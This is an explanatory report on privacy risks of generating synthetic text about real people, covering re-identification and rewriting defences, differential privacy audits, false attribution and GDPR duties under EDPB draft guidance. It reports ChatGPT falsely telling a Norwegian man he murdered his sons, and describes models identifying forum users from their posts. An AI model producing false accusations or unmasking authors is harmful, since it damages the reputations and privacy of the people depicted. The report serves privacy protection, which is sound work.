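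People also become easier to identify as they reveal more facts about themselves. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' film discussions into two sets and tried to match each user across them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Life stories like those described earlier, which a model compiles from hundreds of posts, gather such clues into a single document.

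Rewriting posts one at a time doesn't solve this, because each rewrite may keep the same small trace of the author. The *Aggregation-Aware* method instead treats an account's posts as a bundle. A model first turns each post into a more abstract summary and writes several new versions from it. The software discards the versions closest in style to the original. It then chooses among the rest by looking at the whole bundle, giving each version a score in which lower is better:

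score = α × (similarity to the same author's other bundle) − (1 − α) × (similarity to the nearest bundles by other people)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two aims. A good choice makes an author's posts less similar to one another and more similar to other people's posts.

Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer tested whether rewriting posts hides who wrote them, using posts from 250 Reddit users and 250 bloggers. When the attacker had eight unaltered Reddit posts by the same person, the true author was always among the attacker's top eight candidates. With a single rewritten post, this happened 2.9% of the time, about the same as random guessing. Rewriting was much less protective when the attacker had more posts. With 16 rewritten blog posts, the true author was in the top eight 61.4% of the time, compared with 83.6% and 94.0% for two earlier rewriting methods.

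When the team removed only the bundle-level step, accounts became easier to link, while text quality barely changed. Choosing the versions together therefore seems to make linking harder with little loss of quality. The method also worked when the attacker had to connect journalists' tweets with their news articles. With the better of the team's two rewriting models, the attacker's first guess among 500 journalists was right at most 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

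Sixteen posts is a small number for an active account, so a success rate of 61.4% is a serious limitation. The method also aims to preserve meaning, so some of the events and topics in the original posts remain. For example, a rewritten post can hide the author's writing style but still reveal that they lost their home.

### Differential privacy

The defences so far rely on tests, which cover only the attacks that someone thought to try. Differential privacy instead offers a mathematical guarantee that the released text will look much the same whether or not any one record was in the data. The most common approach limits how much a single record can change the model during training and adds random noise to hide the remaining effect.

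Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be the process that turns a dataset into synthetic text. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular post was in the data. Seeing the synthetic text can multiply the odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, this factor is about 2.7, so the attacker's confidence can rise to 73% at most. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, which hardly limits the attacker because confidence can rise to 99.995%.

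How well differential privacy protects a person depends on what counts as one record. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), like much of the field, defines two datasets as neighbours if they differ by one training example. If each post is an example and someone wrote ten of them, a setting of ε = 1 per post gives that person a weaker guarantee of ε = 10. A data holder can avoid this by treating everything one person wrote as a single record, but that requires more noise.

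Membership inference is an attack that tries to work out whether a record was in the original dataset. The attacker already has the post, but learning that it was in the dataset can still do harm if, for example, everyone in the dataset belonged to an addiction support group. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to differentially private synthetic data, describes attacks that need only the frequencies of word sequences in the released text. For a more sensitive test, Mitchell and colleagues planted invented texts in a collection of emails, trained a model on it, and trained a second model on the first one's synthetic output. They then checked whether the second model assigned higher probability to the planted texts than to similar texts they had left out. Without differential privacy, the synthetic text alone was enough for strong membership inference and sometimes for recovering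 part of a planted text.

Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent evidence in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*. They focused on unusual records, such as those with rare labels, and limited the attacker's false alarms to less than 5%. Without differential privacy, the best attacks detected 34% to 61% of the unusual records that were in the original data. With it, they detected up to about 18%, compared with 5% for guessing.

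Differential privacy greatly reduced leakage, but it protected unusual records less than typical ones. About a tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40% of the remaining leakage. The vulnerable records differed from one generator to another, and no feature of a record predicted whether it would leak, so researchers can't solve the problem by deleting odd-looking posts beforehand.

Applying differential privacy to a single document can remove much of its useful content. Li and colleagues included a differentially private rewriting tool in their comparison. At ε = 10, no attacker identified any of the 53 people, but none of the measured information remained. At ε = 140, attackers identified between 4 and 10 people and 59.3% of the information remained, which was worse than AURA on both measures. The tool applies ε to each word separately, so these values are not comparable with those calculated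 above.

This failure is nearly unavoidable for a text about one event. From a million posts about debt, a model can learn how people write about debt without depending on any single post, so noise can hide each contributor and leave the general pattern intact. When someone asks for ten posts based on one news article, that article is the whole corpus. Without the article, the model would not write about the event, so a system required to produce nearly the same output with or without it could not write the posts.

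A privacy guarantee for each post protects the person who wrote it, but not someone whose arrest is mentioned in many posts. If 300 posts in a corpus mention the same arrest, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so the model can repeat the details of the arrest and still satisfy the guarantee for each post.

### False attribution

When an attacker fails to find the right person, someone else may get the blame. Wen and Li found that when the right person appeared in the search results but the model didn't choose them, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. An attacker with 90% precision, which counts as good in this field, still names the wrong person in one of every ten answers.

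Defences can add to this problem. The bundle-level method deliberately makes an author's posts more like those of the most similar other users, who are the people attribution software is most likely to name instead. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* therefore recommends checking whether wrong guesses concentrate on particular people and taking extra care where the surrounding group is small. Each user bears little risk if the wrong guesses are spread over thousands of accounts, but on a forum with forty members, one of them could be mistaken for the author of someone else's confession.

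False details carry a similar risk. A researcher who moves a story from one small town to another may happen to pick a town where something similar took place. Searching for the new details before release would catch the most obvious matches.

If software traces an invented post to the wrong writer, that person may be harmed more than the real author would be by a correct match. Unlike the real author, who did write something similar, the misidentified person has to prove that they didn't, despite statistical evidence suggesting that they did.

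### The nurse example

Searching for phrases from the ten posts might lead to the newspaper article, which doesn't name the nurse. Style matching would fail because the nurse wrote neither the article nor the posts, but the facts are enough to identify the nurse. The town has one hospital, only a few of its nurses work nights, and probably only one of them is suspended over missing medicines. Colleagues can see who has disappeared from the rota, and an outsider might need only one message from a colleague. Differential privacy can't help, since the posts depend on a single article. The researcher could instead write about "a health worker" at "a hospital" and replace the medicines with some other missing item. All ten posts would need these changes, because a single post that still mentions the night shift and the town's only hospital could identify the nurse.

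## When does generated text count as personal data?

The GDPR covers only personal data, so it applies to a synthetic post only if somebody can connect the post to a living person. A post that meets this test is covered even if a model wrote every word. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), is the most detailed official account of how to tell whether such a connection is possible. The EDPB brings together the authorities that enforce the GDPR, so its guidelines show how regulators are likely to decide, although courts can disagree.

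The guidelines are still a draft. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026 and had not published a final version by early December. The final version may not come soon. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on a different part of the GDPR, took 25 months to go from draft to final text. According to *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, final guidelines usually keep much of the draft.

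### Does the text relate to a person?

Under the EDPB's test, information is personal data if it relates to a human being who is identified or identifiable. Otherwise, it is anonymous.

Information can relate to someone through its content, its purpose or its effect. An employee's file relates to the employee by content, because it describes them. A car's service record relates to the mechanic by purpose if a manager uses it to judge the mechanic's work. A taxi company might collect location data only to plan better routes. If the data also show when each driver takes a break, they relate to the drivers by effect, because the company could treat drivers differently as a result.

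Most synthetic text about real people relates to them through its content. A summary of an arrest describes the person arrested, and a rewritten Reddit post still describes the original poster's problem. Purpose and effect matter when the text is mainly about something else. A generated summary of complaints about a school relates to the head teacher if the governors use it to decide whether the head teacher should keep the job.

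Information about a person can be personal data even if it is false. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which would make no sense if false statements fell outside the definition. The Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), wrote in its 2007 opinion on the concept of personal data that information need not be true or proven. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, so opinions count as well. The EDPB cites both and adds its own example, in which someone reads that green is a popular colour and infers that Connor likes green. That inference is personal data about Connor even if it is wrong.

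None of these authorities deals with words that a model has invented for someone. It is hard to argue that an openly fictional monologue contains no information about anybody when it starts from a real event and readers can identify the person involved, because they will learn some true things about that person and may believe some false ones.

### Whose knowledge counts

Whether a text identifies someone depends on who reads it. A stranger may have no idea who wrote a post, while the writer's sister may recognize the author immediately. Two recent rulings show how the Court of Justice decides whose perspective counts. Both concerned EU bodies, which have their own data-protection regulation with the same definition of personal data as the GDPR.

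*OC v Commission* (2024) concerned a press release by the EU's anti-fraud office about a Greek scientist it suspected of research funding fraud. The release didn't name her, but it mentioned her nationality, her father's occupation and the size of her grant, and a journalist identified her. The Court noted that press releases are meant for journalists, including investigative journalists, who are better at research than an average person. The test for whether she was identifiable therefore had to include what they could work out. A synthetic dataset that anyone can download may also reach skilled and well-informed readers, so checking what a casual reader would notice is not enough.

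*EDPS v SRB* (2025) concerned data sent to a single recipient. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte after pseudonymising them, which meant replacing each name with a code that only the SRB could match to a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, found that the SRB should have told the commenters about Deloitte.

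The Court agreed that the duty to inform people depends on what the SRB knew when it collected the comments, not on what Deloitte could see. But it also held that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. The Brussels lawyer Wery (2025) explains in *Pseudonymisation* that the same data can stop being personal once they reach a recipient who cannot identify anyone.

Following these rulings, the EDPB asks for whom the data are supposed to be anonymous. If the data stay in a locked archive, only people who might get into it matter, but if a researcher publishes them, any reader could matter. A company that runs a model on the researcher's behalf must assess the data from the researcher's viewpoint, even if its own staff recognise nobody. If the researcher is likely to pass the posts to someone who may be able to identify the person, the posts are personal data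 for the researcher too.

People who might identify someone include colleagues, neighbours, rogue employees and cybercriminals, though not all of them matter in every case. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute keeps a table of patients' diagnoses behind strong security. It accepts that the table may leak one day but thinks a leak is extremely unlikely to reach anyone who knows the patients. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a table on a public website.

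Data is anonymous if the likelihood of identifying anyone from it is insignificant in practice, for instance because identification would take disproportionate time, money and labour, or because the law forbids it. The argument that identification costs too much is getting weaker. In the experiment described earlier, a model with web search identified forum users for a few dollars each, and the EDPB expects AI agents to cut the cost further.

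The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify the people in the data, and it doesn't treat a ban in a contract as a ban in law. A research licence that forbids users to identify anyone can therefore support technical protections but not replace them. Data that were anonymous when released can become personal later, as tools improve or more information about the person appears online.

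### The three criteria

The EDPB offers three criteria for testing a dataset. It uses "record" to mean everything in the data known to relate to the same person, so ten posts about one person form a single record even if they occupy ten rows.

| Criterion | The data pass if | How synthetic posts could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | no combination of details is unique to one person | A post describes the only film critic who moved to Canada in 2019 |
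| No linkage | nobody can match a record to the same person's record elsewhere | A rewritten post keeps a rare phrase from a public one |
| No inference | nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person | Posts based on an addiction forum reveal that a particular person was a member |

A conclusion is specific if it concerns a single identifiable person. It is meaningful if it relies on the data being tested, could affect the person's rights or interests, and could not have come from general knowledge or population data. "Connor likes green" is specific but not meaningful, because it is inferred from green's popularity among people in general. The statement that green is popular therefore remains anonymous, although the inference about Connor is personal data.

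Synthetic data can fail the no-inference criterion when someone queries the data with facts they already know about a person and learns something new. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes this as a warning to organisations that assume model output is always anonymous.

Data that pass all three criteria are safely anonymous. If they fail one, the holder has to check whether the failure would let someone pick out a real person and treat them differently. This check matters a great deal for social-media posts because nearly any long post contains a unique combination of details, so a faithful rewrite of a real one will usually fail on record isolation. A post about a wholly invented person can be just as unusual and still pass, because its details describe no real person.

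The EDPB shows how the extra step works for linkage. Suppose someone matches a record with another dataset by sex, year of birth and partial postcode, a combination that several people share. The match alone doesn't identify anyone, but a name in the other dataset would. If that dataset adds only a few more details, the holder tests the combined data against the three criteria again.

For data to count as personal, an attacker must be confident enough in an identification to act on it, though not certain. In another of the EDPB's examples, an analyst infers employees' salaries and gets one right but can't tell which one, and the data still count as anonymous. By this standard, attribution software that names the right influencer a fifth of the time, with no sign of which guesses are correct, might not make the posts personal data. Software that gives a name only when there is good reason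 to trust the match probably would, even if it identified just one person, because the EDPB counts a technique as successful if it works on a single individual.

If one person in a dataset is identifiable, the EDPB would treat the entire dataset as containing personal data unless the holder handles the identifiable records separately.

A data holder can start with a simpler check that ignores differences in what people know and can do. If nobody could identify anyone from the data, even with every resource, the data are anonymous. If somebody could, the holder can then ask whether anyone likely to see the data has the resources to do so. Because the simpler check may treat some anonymous data as personal, outsiders can't use it to prove that a holder has broken the law.

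### Removing one person and comparing

The no-inference criterion requires the holder to know whether a conclusion about someone comes from that person's data or from general patterns. Ideally the holder would trace how the inference works, but a language model is usually too opaque for that. The EDPB's alternative is to produce the output twice, once from the full source data and once from a copy without one person's records, and check whether the inference still works with the second output.

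Suppose someone can infer a fact about a man called John Smith from a generated text. If they could infer it just as well from text generated by the same process after everything relating to Smith was removed from the source data, the fact doesn't come from Smith's data. If they could infer it only when his data was included, it does, and the generated text relates to Smith.

Differential privacy uses a similar comparison, but its guarantee often covers only one post at a time. Here D′ also leaves out posts that other people wrote about Smith, so if 300 posts described the same arrest, D′ would exclude them all. The EDPB asks whether the output leads to a "significantly different" belief about the person, one that could change how somebody acts. It sets no numerical limit like differential privacy's ε.

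A model trained on posts by 20,000 people, including Smith, might generate 50,000 synthetic posts about debt. A reader who knows Smith's age and home town might infer from them that he probably owes money on a credit card. If synthetic posts generated without Smith's data support the same guess, it is based on patterns in the wider population. This is probably true for most of the 20,000 people, because many others wrote similar things.

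Smith's position is different if he is the only person in the data who keeps bees and borrowed money to sue his brother, and a synthetic post describes a beekeeper who did the same. The model would almost certainly not have written that post without Smith's posts. The synthetic corpus can therefore be anonymous for thousands of contributors and still contain personal data about him.

Finding people like Smith is difficult. Training the model 20,000 more times would cost far too much. Testing only the contributors who look unusual would miss some, because the audits described earlier found no feature that predicted which records would leak. A holder who has deleted the source data can't run the comparison and has to show instead that the inference could have come from general knowledge.

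The comparison can also mislead if the model learned a news story from the web during training. Removing the article from the prompt may then barely change the output, so the text would wrongly appear not to depend on the person's data. The comparison is reliable only if D also includes whatever the model had learned about the person. It is unnecessary when the text names someone, because the EDPB treats data containing a person's name as clearly not anonymous.

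### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) quotes the proposed text. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a potential later recipient could identify them.

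The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Commission said it wanted to take account of the Court's case law on pseudonymised data. The Commission presented the wider package as quick relief for businesses, public bodies and citizens. A company that holds pseudonymised data but has no realistic access to the key would have a clear rule to rely on.

In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS objected that the change would go further than *EDPS v SRB* and ignore earlier rulings that read the definition broadly. In their view, the Court had said that impersonal data can become personal when a holder makes them available to someone able to identify the person, and had not limited this to particular kinds of transfer. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White,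 in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

The National Law Review article argues that the authorities read the ruling selectively. The Court also rejected the idea that pseudonymised data are personal for everyone, and the EDPB's own draft guidelines now accept this. The article concedes that the sentence about later recipients creates uncertainty, but favours rewording it over dropping the reform.

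That sentence matters most for synthetic text. Suppose a researcher posts a set of rewritten posts online and can't identify anyone in them, but some readers can. Under the EDPB's approach, the researcher is publishing personal data. Under the Commission's wording, the researcher could argue that the posts were never personal data in their hands, so the GDPR's duties never applied. The authorities have the stronger argument, because publication exposes the people depicted.

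The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, deleted the proposed new definition of personal data in its first compromise text, from February 2026. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* described the reform as all but dead. But in August, *Trio of EU countries differ over personal data definition in Digital Omnibus* (Tar, 2026) reported that Germany and Sweden still wanted to exclude information from the rules when an organisation can't identify the person, while Portugal wanted no change. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reported that a September draft kept the general definition but treated pseudonymised data as not personal for an organisation that can't identify the individual.

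The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in a press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The Council also wants the EDPB to give technical and legal advice on pseudonymisation and anonymisation. Barczentewicz, who supports reform, had complained in June in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the Council was giving more power to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

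The law has not changed yet. The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and only then can it start negotiating with the Council. That position is hard to predict. *Ranking* (2026), an analysis by the privacy campaign group noyb, covers more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament had tabled by October to the GDPR and online-tracking parts of the package.

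### The dead, companies and groups

The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, though member states can make their own rules, and Denmark extends protection for ten years after death. In most of the EU, a researcher could therefore have a model write posts in a murder victim's voice without processing the victim's personal data. The posts may still relate to living people. For example, readers can infer something about a dead woman's children from an invented post about her hereditary illness. Distress alone probably wouldn't give her relatives a claim under the GDPR, because the text has to be about them or affect how others treat them.

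Information about a company is not in itself personal data, so the two publishers that Google's AI Overviews confused with disreputable firms could not use the GDPR to protect their own reputations. Information about an organisation can still relate to the people in it. For example, a generated review saying that a one-person bakery poisoned its customers is clearly about the baker.

A statement about a large group is usually anonymous because it singles nobody out. If a model writes a hundred posts that make poor people look like drug users, the GDPR gives poor people as a group no way to object. But a statement about a small group relates to each person in it if it applies to every member. In one of the EDPB's examples, a manager learns that the whole team answered a survey about the company's culture and that nobody gave a score above 3 out of 5, so the manager knows that each member is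 critical of the culture.

### The nurse example

The posts relate to the nurse through their content, and the invented confession counts as much as the real suspension. Because anyone can download the dataset, the test is whether anyone who might read it could identify the nurse, including colleagues and any journalist who calls the hospital. Under the current definition, it makes no difference that the researcher doesn't know the nurse's name.

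The comparison is clear here because the source data are one article about one person. Removing Smith from the debt corpus leaves posts by 19,999 other people, which are enough to reproduce most of what the corpus suggests about him. If the researcher removes the article, nothing remains that could lead the model to write about a suspended night nurse at this town's only hospital, so the ten posts are personal data. If the researcher had drawn on thousands of stories about hospital staff and none of the posts had kept details from this article, removing it would have changed almost nothing, and the posts would probably be anonymous with respect to this nurse.

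## What does data-protection law require of those who generate it?

The GDPR imposes duties at every stage of generating text about a real person, though it doesn't forbid the practice. Most of these duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data.

Two EDPB drafts explain how regulators read these duties. *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) covers researchers. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) covers private companies that scrape the web (copy pages automatically) to train generative models. Neither deals directly with someone who pastes a single article into a prompt, but the duties come from the GDPR itself and apply there too.

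### Who is responsible, and from when

In research, the controller is usually the university or company, and individual researchers act under its authority. The main exception is a fully independent researcher with no affiliation. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025), a framework for handling social-media data lawfully, would treat researchers as joint controllers with their institutions, because researchers choose how to collect and transform the data. This would make the people who take those decisions responsible for them, but it would also expose junior researchers to legal claims, and the European Data Protection Board doesn't read the law that way.

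A company that only runs the model on the controller's instructions is a processor and has narrower duties. If it also uses the prompts to train its own models, it becomes a controller for that training. When one party scrapes a dataset and another trains a model on it, each is usually responsible for its own part.

The GDPR also applies to controllers with no EU establishment if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Collecting months of someone's posts in order to imitate them probably counts as monitoring, while pasting in one news article probably doesn't. Oh and colleagues describe the scope too broadly when they write that the regulation applies to any processing of data about people in the EU, wherever the researcher is.

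Data-protection duties begin before any synthetic text exists, because collecting, storing and editing personal data are all forms of processing. The EDPB states that anonymising data is also processing and needs a legal basis. The same must be true of giving real posts to a model to obtain synthetic ones. If the research and the anonymising form one set of operations with the same purpose, a single legal basis may cover both.

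The European Data Protection Board advises developers to consider using synthetic data instead of personal data before they scrape anything, and to replace real data with synthetic data afterwards where feasible. The first step only helps if the synthetic data is not made from the posts the developer was about to collect. It could come, for example, from a model given only a general description. A developer who scrapes real posts to generate synthetic ones has still processed the real posts, even if the released file contains no personal data.

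### Purpose, and what counts as research

A controller must choose a specific purpose before collecting personal data and collect only the data necessary for that purpose. Oh and colleagues give the example of scraping entire Reddit forums in case some posts prove useful, which the GDPR doesn't allow.

Someone who holds data for one purpose can normally reuse it only for a compatible one, but the GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible. A newspaper that stores readers' comments to run its website could therefore pass them to a university for research without testing whether the purposes are compatible, although both would still need a legal basis. The presumption doesn't cover data collected for research and reused for something else, so a university that collected posts for a study would have to do the test before using them to build a commercial chatbot.

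Controllers have a reason to describe their work as research, because research status brings other advantages, including longer data storage and exceptions to some individual rights. The EDPB offers six factors for judging whether work qualifies.

| Factor | What the EDPB looks for | How a synthetic-text project might fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A systematic approach, with a hypothesis or at least a stated objective | The team generates posts with no question in mind |
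| Ethics | Adherence to the ethical standards of the field | Nobody considers the people depicted |
| Openness | Verifiable results that others can see and criticise | The company never shares its methods or results |
| Independence | Qualified researchers who can choose their questions and publish | The marketing department decides what to report |
| Aim | Adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, even if someone also profits | The posts only promote a product |
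| Contribution | Potential to add knowledge or apply it in new ways | The output answers nothing that anyone wanted to know |

Work that meets all six criteria is presumed to be scientific. If it misses one or more, the controller can still argue that the work is scientific but has to be able to prove it. In the EDPB's examples, a start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university, under ethical review, qualifies, but a retailer that analyses its customers to plan its marketing does not.

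According to Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026), the proposed Digital Omnibus would add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR, and no EU law currently has one in its operative provisions. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* (27 November 2026) welcomes the idea but asks lawmakers to define research by its methods, not by its expected contribution to innovation. The wording could decide whether a team that only repeats another team's synthetic-data experiment gets the research exceptions.

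### Choosing a legal basis

The GDPR requires one of six legal bases for every use of personal data. Consent is the most familiar, but it is rarely practical for scraped posts because the scraper has no relationship with the people who wrote them. According to the EDPB, people don't consent to scraping by putting their data online, or by having a website without a robots.txt file, which tells automated programs which pages to avoid.

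Public universities often rely on a task in the public interest. A law must give them that task, and the EDPB lists examples from countries including Finland, France and Sweden. Private institutes and companies more often rely on legitimate interest, which public authorities can't use for their official tasks.

Legitimate interest has three conditions. Suppose a private institute wants to turn real posts about debt into test questions for chatbots. Its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, which is easy to show here. Using real posts must also be necessary, so the institute fails this condition if a less intrusive method, such as writing questions about invented people, would test the chatbots equally well. Finally, the interests and rights of the people who wrote the posts must not outweigh the institute's interest.

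In that last step, the balancing test, the controller must consider how sensitive the posts are, what the writers could reasonably expect and what might happen to them. The EDPB allows genuine research to carry significant weight. Extra protections can also help the controller, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR requires. For example, an unconditional right to opt out might count, but a legally required impact assessment would not. If the risks remain too great, the controller must find another legal basis or stop.

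In one of the EDPB's examples, a private institute collects public social-media posts to study how people write in a particular dialect. After analysing the risks and adding safeguards, it relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis. It later wants to use the same posts to develop an app that helps dialect speakers with their spelling, and to study how their writing improves. Because this is also research, the institute does not have to carry out the compatibility test, but it must repeat the balancing test for the new use.

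For developers, much depends on which platform the posts came from. The EDPB thinks people can reasonably expect their posts to be scraped for AI if they use an open platform that doesn't prohibit scraping and warns them that it may happen, but not if the platform blocks scrapers and says AI developers may not use its users' data.

Someone who expects a company to train a model on their posts may still not expect the model to write as them. Two of the EDPB's examples suggest that this difference matters. In the first, the developer of a text model will generally pass the balancing test if it uses only freely accessible material that people have manifestly made public themselves and takes precautions against the model reproducing it. In the second, a developer that gathers voice recordings for a voice-generation tool, with no measures against malicious reuse, can't rely on legitimate interest.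 A tool built to imitate particular people's writing is more like the voice tool.

Data-protection law applies even when copyright law permits the use of a text. Oh and colleagues explain that EU copyright law lets research organisations, but not companies, mine text even where a platform's terms forbid it, though the GDPR applies to both. White reports that the Council's negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus would make AI training easier, but that position isn't law.

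### Health, politics and other sensitive subjects

The GDPR prohibits using special-category data, such as data about a person's health, political opinions, religion or sexuality, unless an exception applies. A controller needs both an exception and a legal basis. The prohibition also covers sensitive facts that someone could deduce from the data or that a model infers. If a model generates a statement that a user is depressed, based on their late-night posts, that statement is probably special-category data, even if the posts never mentioned health and the statement is wrong.

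The exceptions include explicit consent and national laws that permit research. The one most relevant to social media covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The EDPB says the person must have intended, by a clear and deliberate act, to show the information to the general public. A researcher should check that the platform didn't make the posts public by default.

The EDPB illustrates this with two studies of social-media posts. In the first, a private institute studies how heavy social-media use affects young adults' mental health. It checks the platform's privacy policy and settings and finds that profiles are public only if users actively make them so. The institute can then use health information from public profiles, relying on legitimate interest together with the exception. It also replaces names with codes, tells users about the study through the platform and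 lets them object. In the second, political scientists at a public university study opinions that politicians have expressed on public profiles and in the media. The exception applies because the politicians published those opinions themselves.

The example about politicians is easy to accept, since they want voters to know their views. The mental-health example gives researchers more leeway than the EDPB's own test suggests it should. A teenager may have made a profile public to share holiday photographs and forgotten about it by the time they posted about a panic attack. A careful researcher should consider the content of the post as well as the account's privacy setting.

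It also matters who published the information. Someone who blogs about their own cancer treatment may have made that information manifestly public, but a friend who posts a photograph from the hospital hasn't done so on their behalf, and neither has a newspaper that reports the diagnosis without their involvement. A researcher may therefore be allowed to use a sentence about the illness from the patient's blog but not the same sentence from the local news.

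The exception for sensitive data that a person has made public covers only what that person published. The Court of Justice held in *Schrems v Meta* (2024) that a man who had spoken publicly about his sexual orientation had not allowed Meta to use other data about it. Likewise, a blogger who writes about their diabetes has not made public any depression they developed later. If a model invents an illness for someone, the exception can't apply, because the person had no such illness to make public.

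Developers who scrape millions of pages will collect some sensitive data however careful they are. For them, the EDPB draws on *GC and Others* (2019), in which the Court of Justice applied the prohibition on processing such data to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A developer may benefit from the same limit if its work resembles a search engine's in relevant ways, if it collects the sensitive data only incidentally and if it can't reliably tell in advance what it will collect. It also has to filter sources beforehand, delete sensitive data once found, stop the model from revealing any that remains and keep checking the output. A developer who chooses an addiction forum in order to imitate its members isn't collecting their health data incidentally.

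### Alleged crimes

Article 10 of the GDPR has a stricter rule for data about criminal convictions and offences. A controller may use such data only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises the use and provides safeguards. Unlike the rules on health data, Article 10 has no exception for people who consent or who have made the information public themselves.

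Much crime reporting falls under Article 10. In *GC and Others*, the Court of Justice held that information about an investigation or trial is data about offences, whether or not the proceedings showed that the person had committed one. It is less certain whether the rule covers an employer's private suspicion. It probably covers an invented confession to a crime, since false information about a person can still be personal data and a confession concerns an offence.

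Whether a researcher can use court reports depends on the country. Danish law, for example, allows scientific studies of significant importance to society to use sensitive data and data about offences, but restricts what researchers may pass on. Journalists usually rely on separate exemptions. Before turning crime news into synthetic posts, a researcher should find out which national law permits it, because a general appeal to legitimate interest is not enough.

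### Telling the people depicted

People can't object to a dataset they don't know about, so a controller that gets personal data from a source other than the person concerned normally has to tell that person who it is, what it is doing with the data, where the data came from and what rights they have. It must do so within a month, or by the time it first discloses the data if that is sooner. The EDPB applies the same duty to new personal data that researchers generate, such as a diagnosis they infer from someone's answers. By the same reasoning, a researcher who has a model write posts about an identifiable person should normally tell that person.

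A controller can skip individual notices if giving them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Whether the effort is disproportionate depends on how many people are involved, how old the data are and what protections are in place. In one EDPB example, a developer that collects up to twenty years of forum posts, with no names or addresses attached, may publish a notice on its website instead. In another, a developer that collects two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people, along with their full names and email addresses, has to contact them. By this standard, a controller whose project depicts one traceable person could rarely claim disproportionate effort.

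A further exception lets researchers use people's data without telling them if telling them would make the study impossible or seriously damage it. The EDPB describes a study of how teachers, police officers and medical staff report suspected child abuse. The researchers needn't tell the suspected parents, who would inevitably object and so ruin the study. The researchers still need ethical approval, coded data, secure storage and limited retention.

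It is a little uncomfortable to deny people individual notice because they would use it to object. The exception is easier to defend in a study that protects children and keeps its records confidential than in one that publishes invented posts. The EDPB calls the lack of such notice a serious interference with people's rights and allows it only where strictly necessary. Researchers should still publish a general notice, or tell people individually once doing so can no longer harm the study.

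### Accuracy when the text is invented

Personal data must be accurate, and a controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate given the purpose they are used for. The EDPB applies this requirement to both a model's training data and its output. It recommends that developers prefer official and well-maintained sources, record when they scraped each page and check random samples for errors.

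These steps suit a chatbot meant to give facts, but are less suited to a dataset of deliberate inventions. The dataset's creator could argue that a post labelled as invented is accurate for its purpose, because nobody offers it as a fact about anyone. That argument is reasonable for an obviously fictional character who borrows a few traits from a real person. It is weaker for a realistic first-person confession attributed to someone readers can identify, particularly if others can copy the dataset without its documentation.

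The best-known attempt to enforce the principle against a language model concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third and had received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime, but he does have three sons, and the answer correctly named his home town, Trondheim. He complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply, according to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed on his behalf with Norway's data-protection authority on 20 March 2025.

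The group asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and to adjust the model until it gave accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for limits on the use of his data during the investigation and suggested a fine. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but the group's lawyers argue in *AI hallucinations* (noyb, 2025) that a company can't escape a legal duty by announcing that it doesn't comply.

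The complainants are probably right that a general disclaimer isn't enough on its own. But the duty is to take reasonable steps, and one false answer doesn't prove that a company failed to take them. The complaint's weakest point is that it infers a breach from the false story without identifying a precaution that OpenAI should have taken and didn't. OpenAI would still have to show what it had done, because the GDPR makes controllers responsible for demonstrating compliance.

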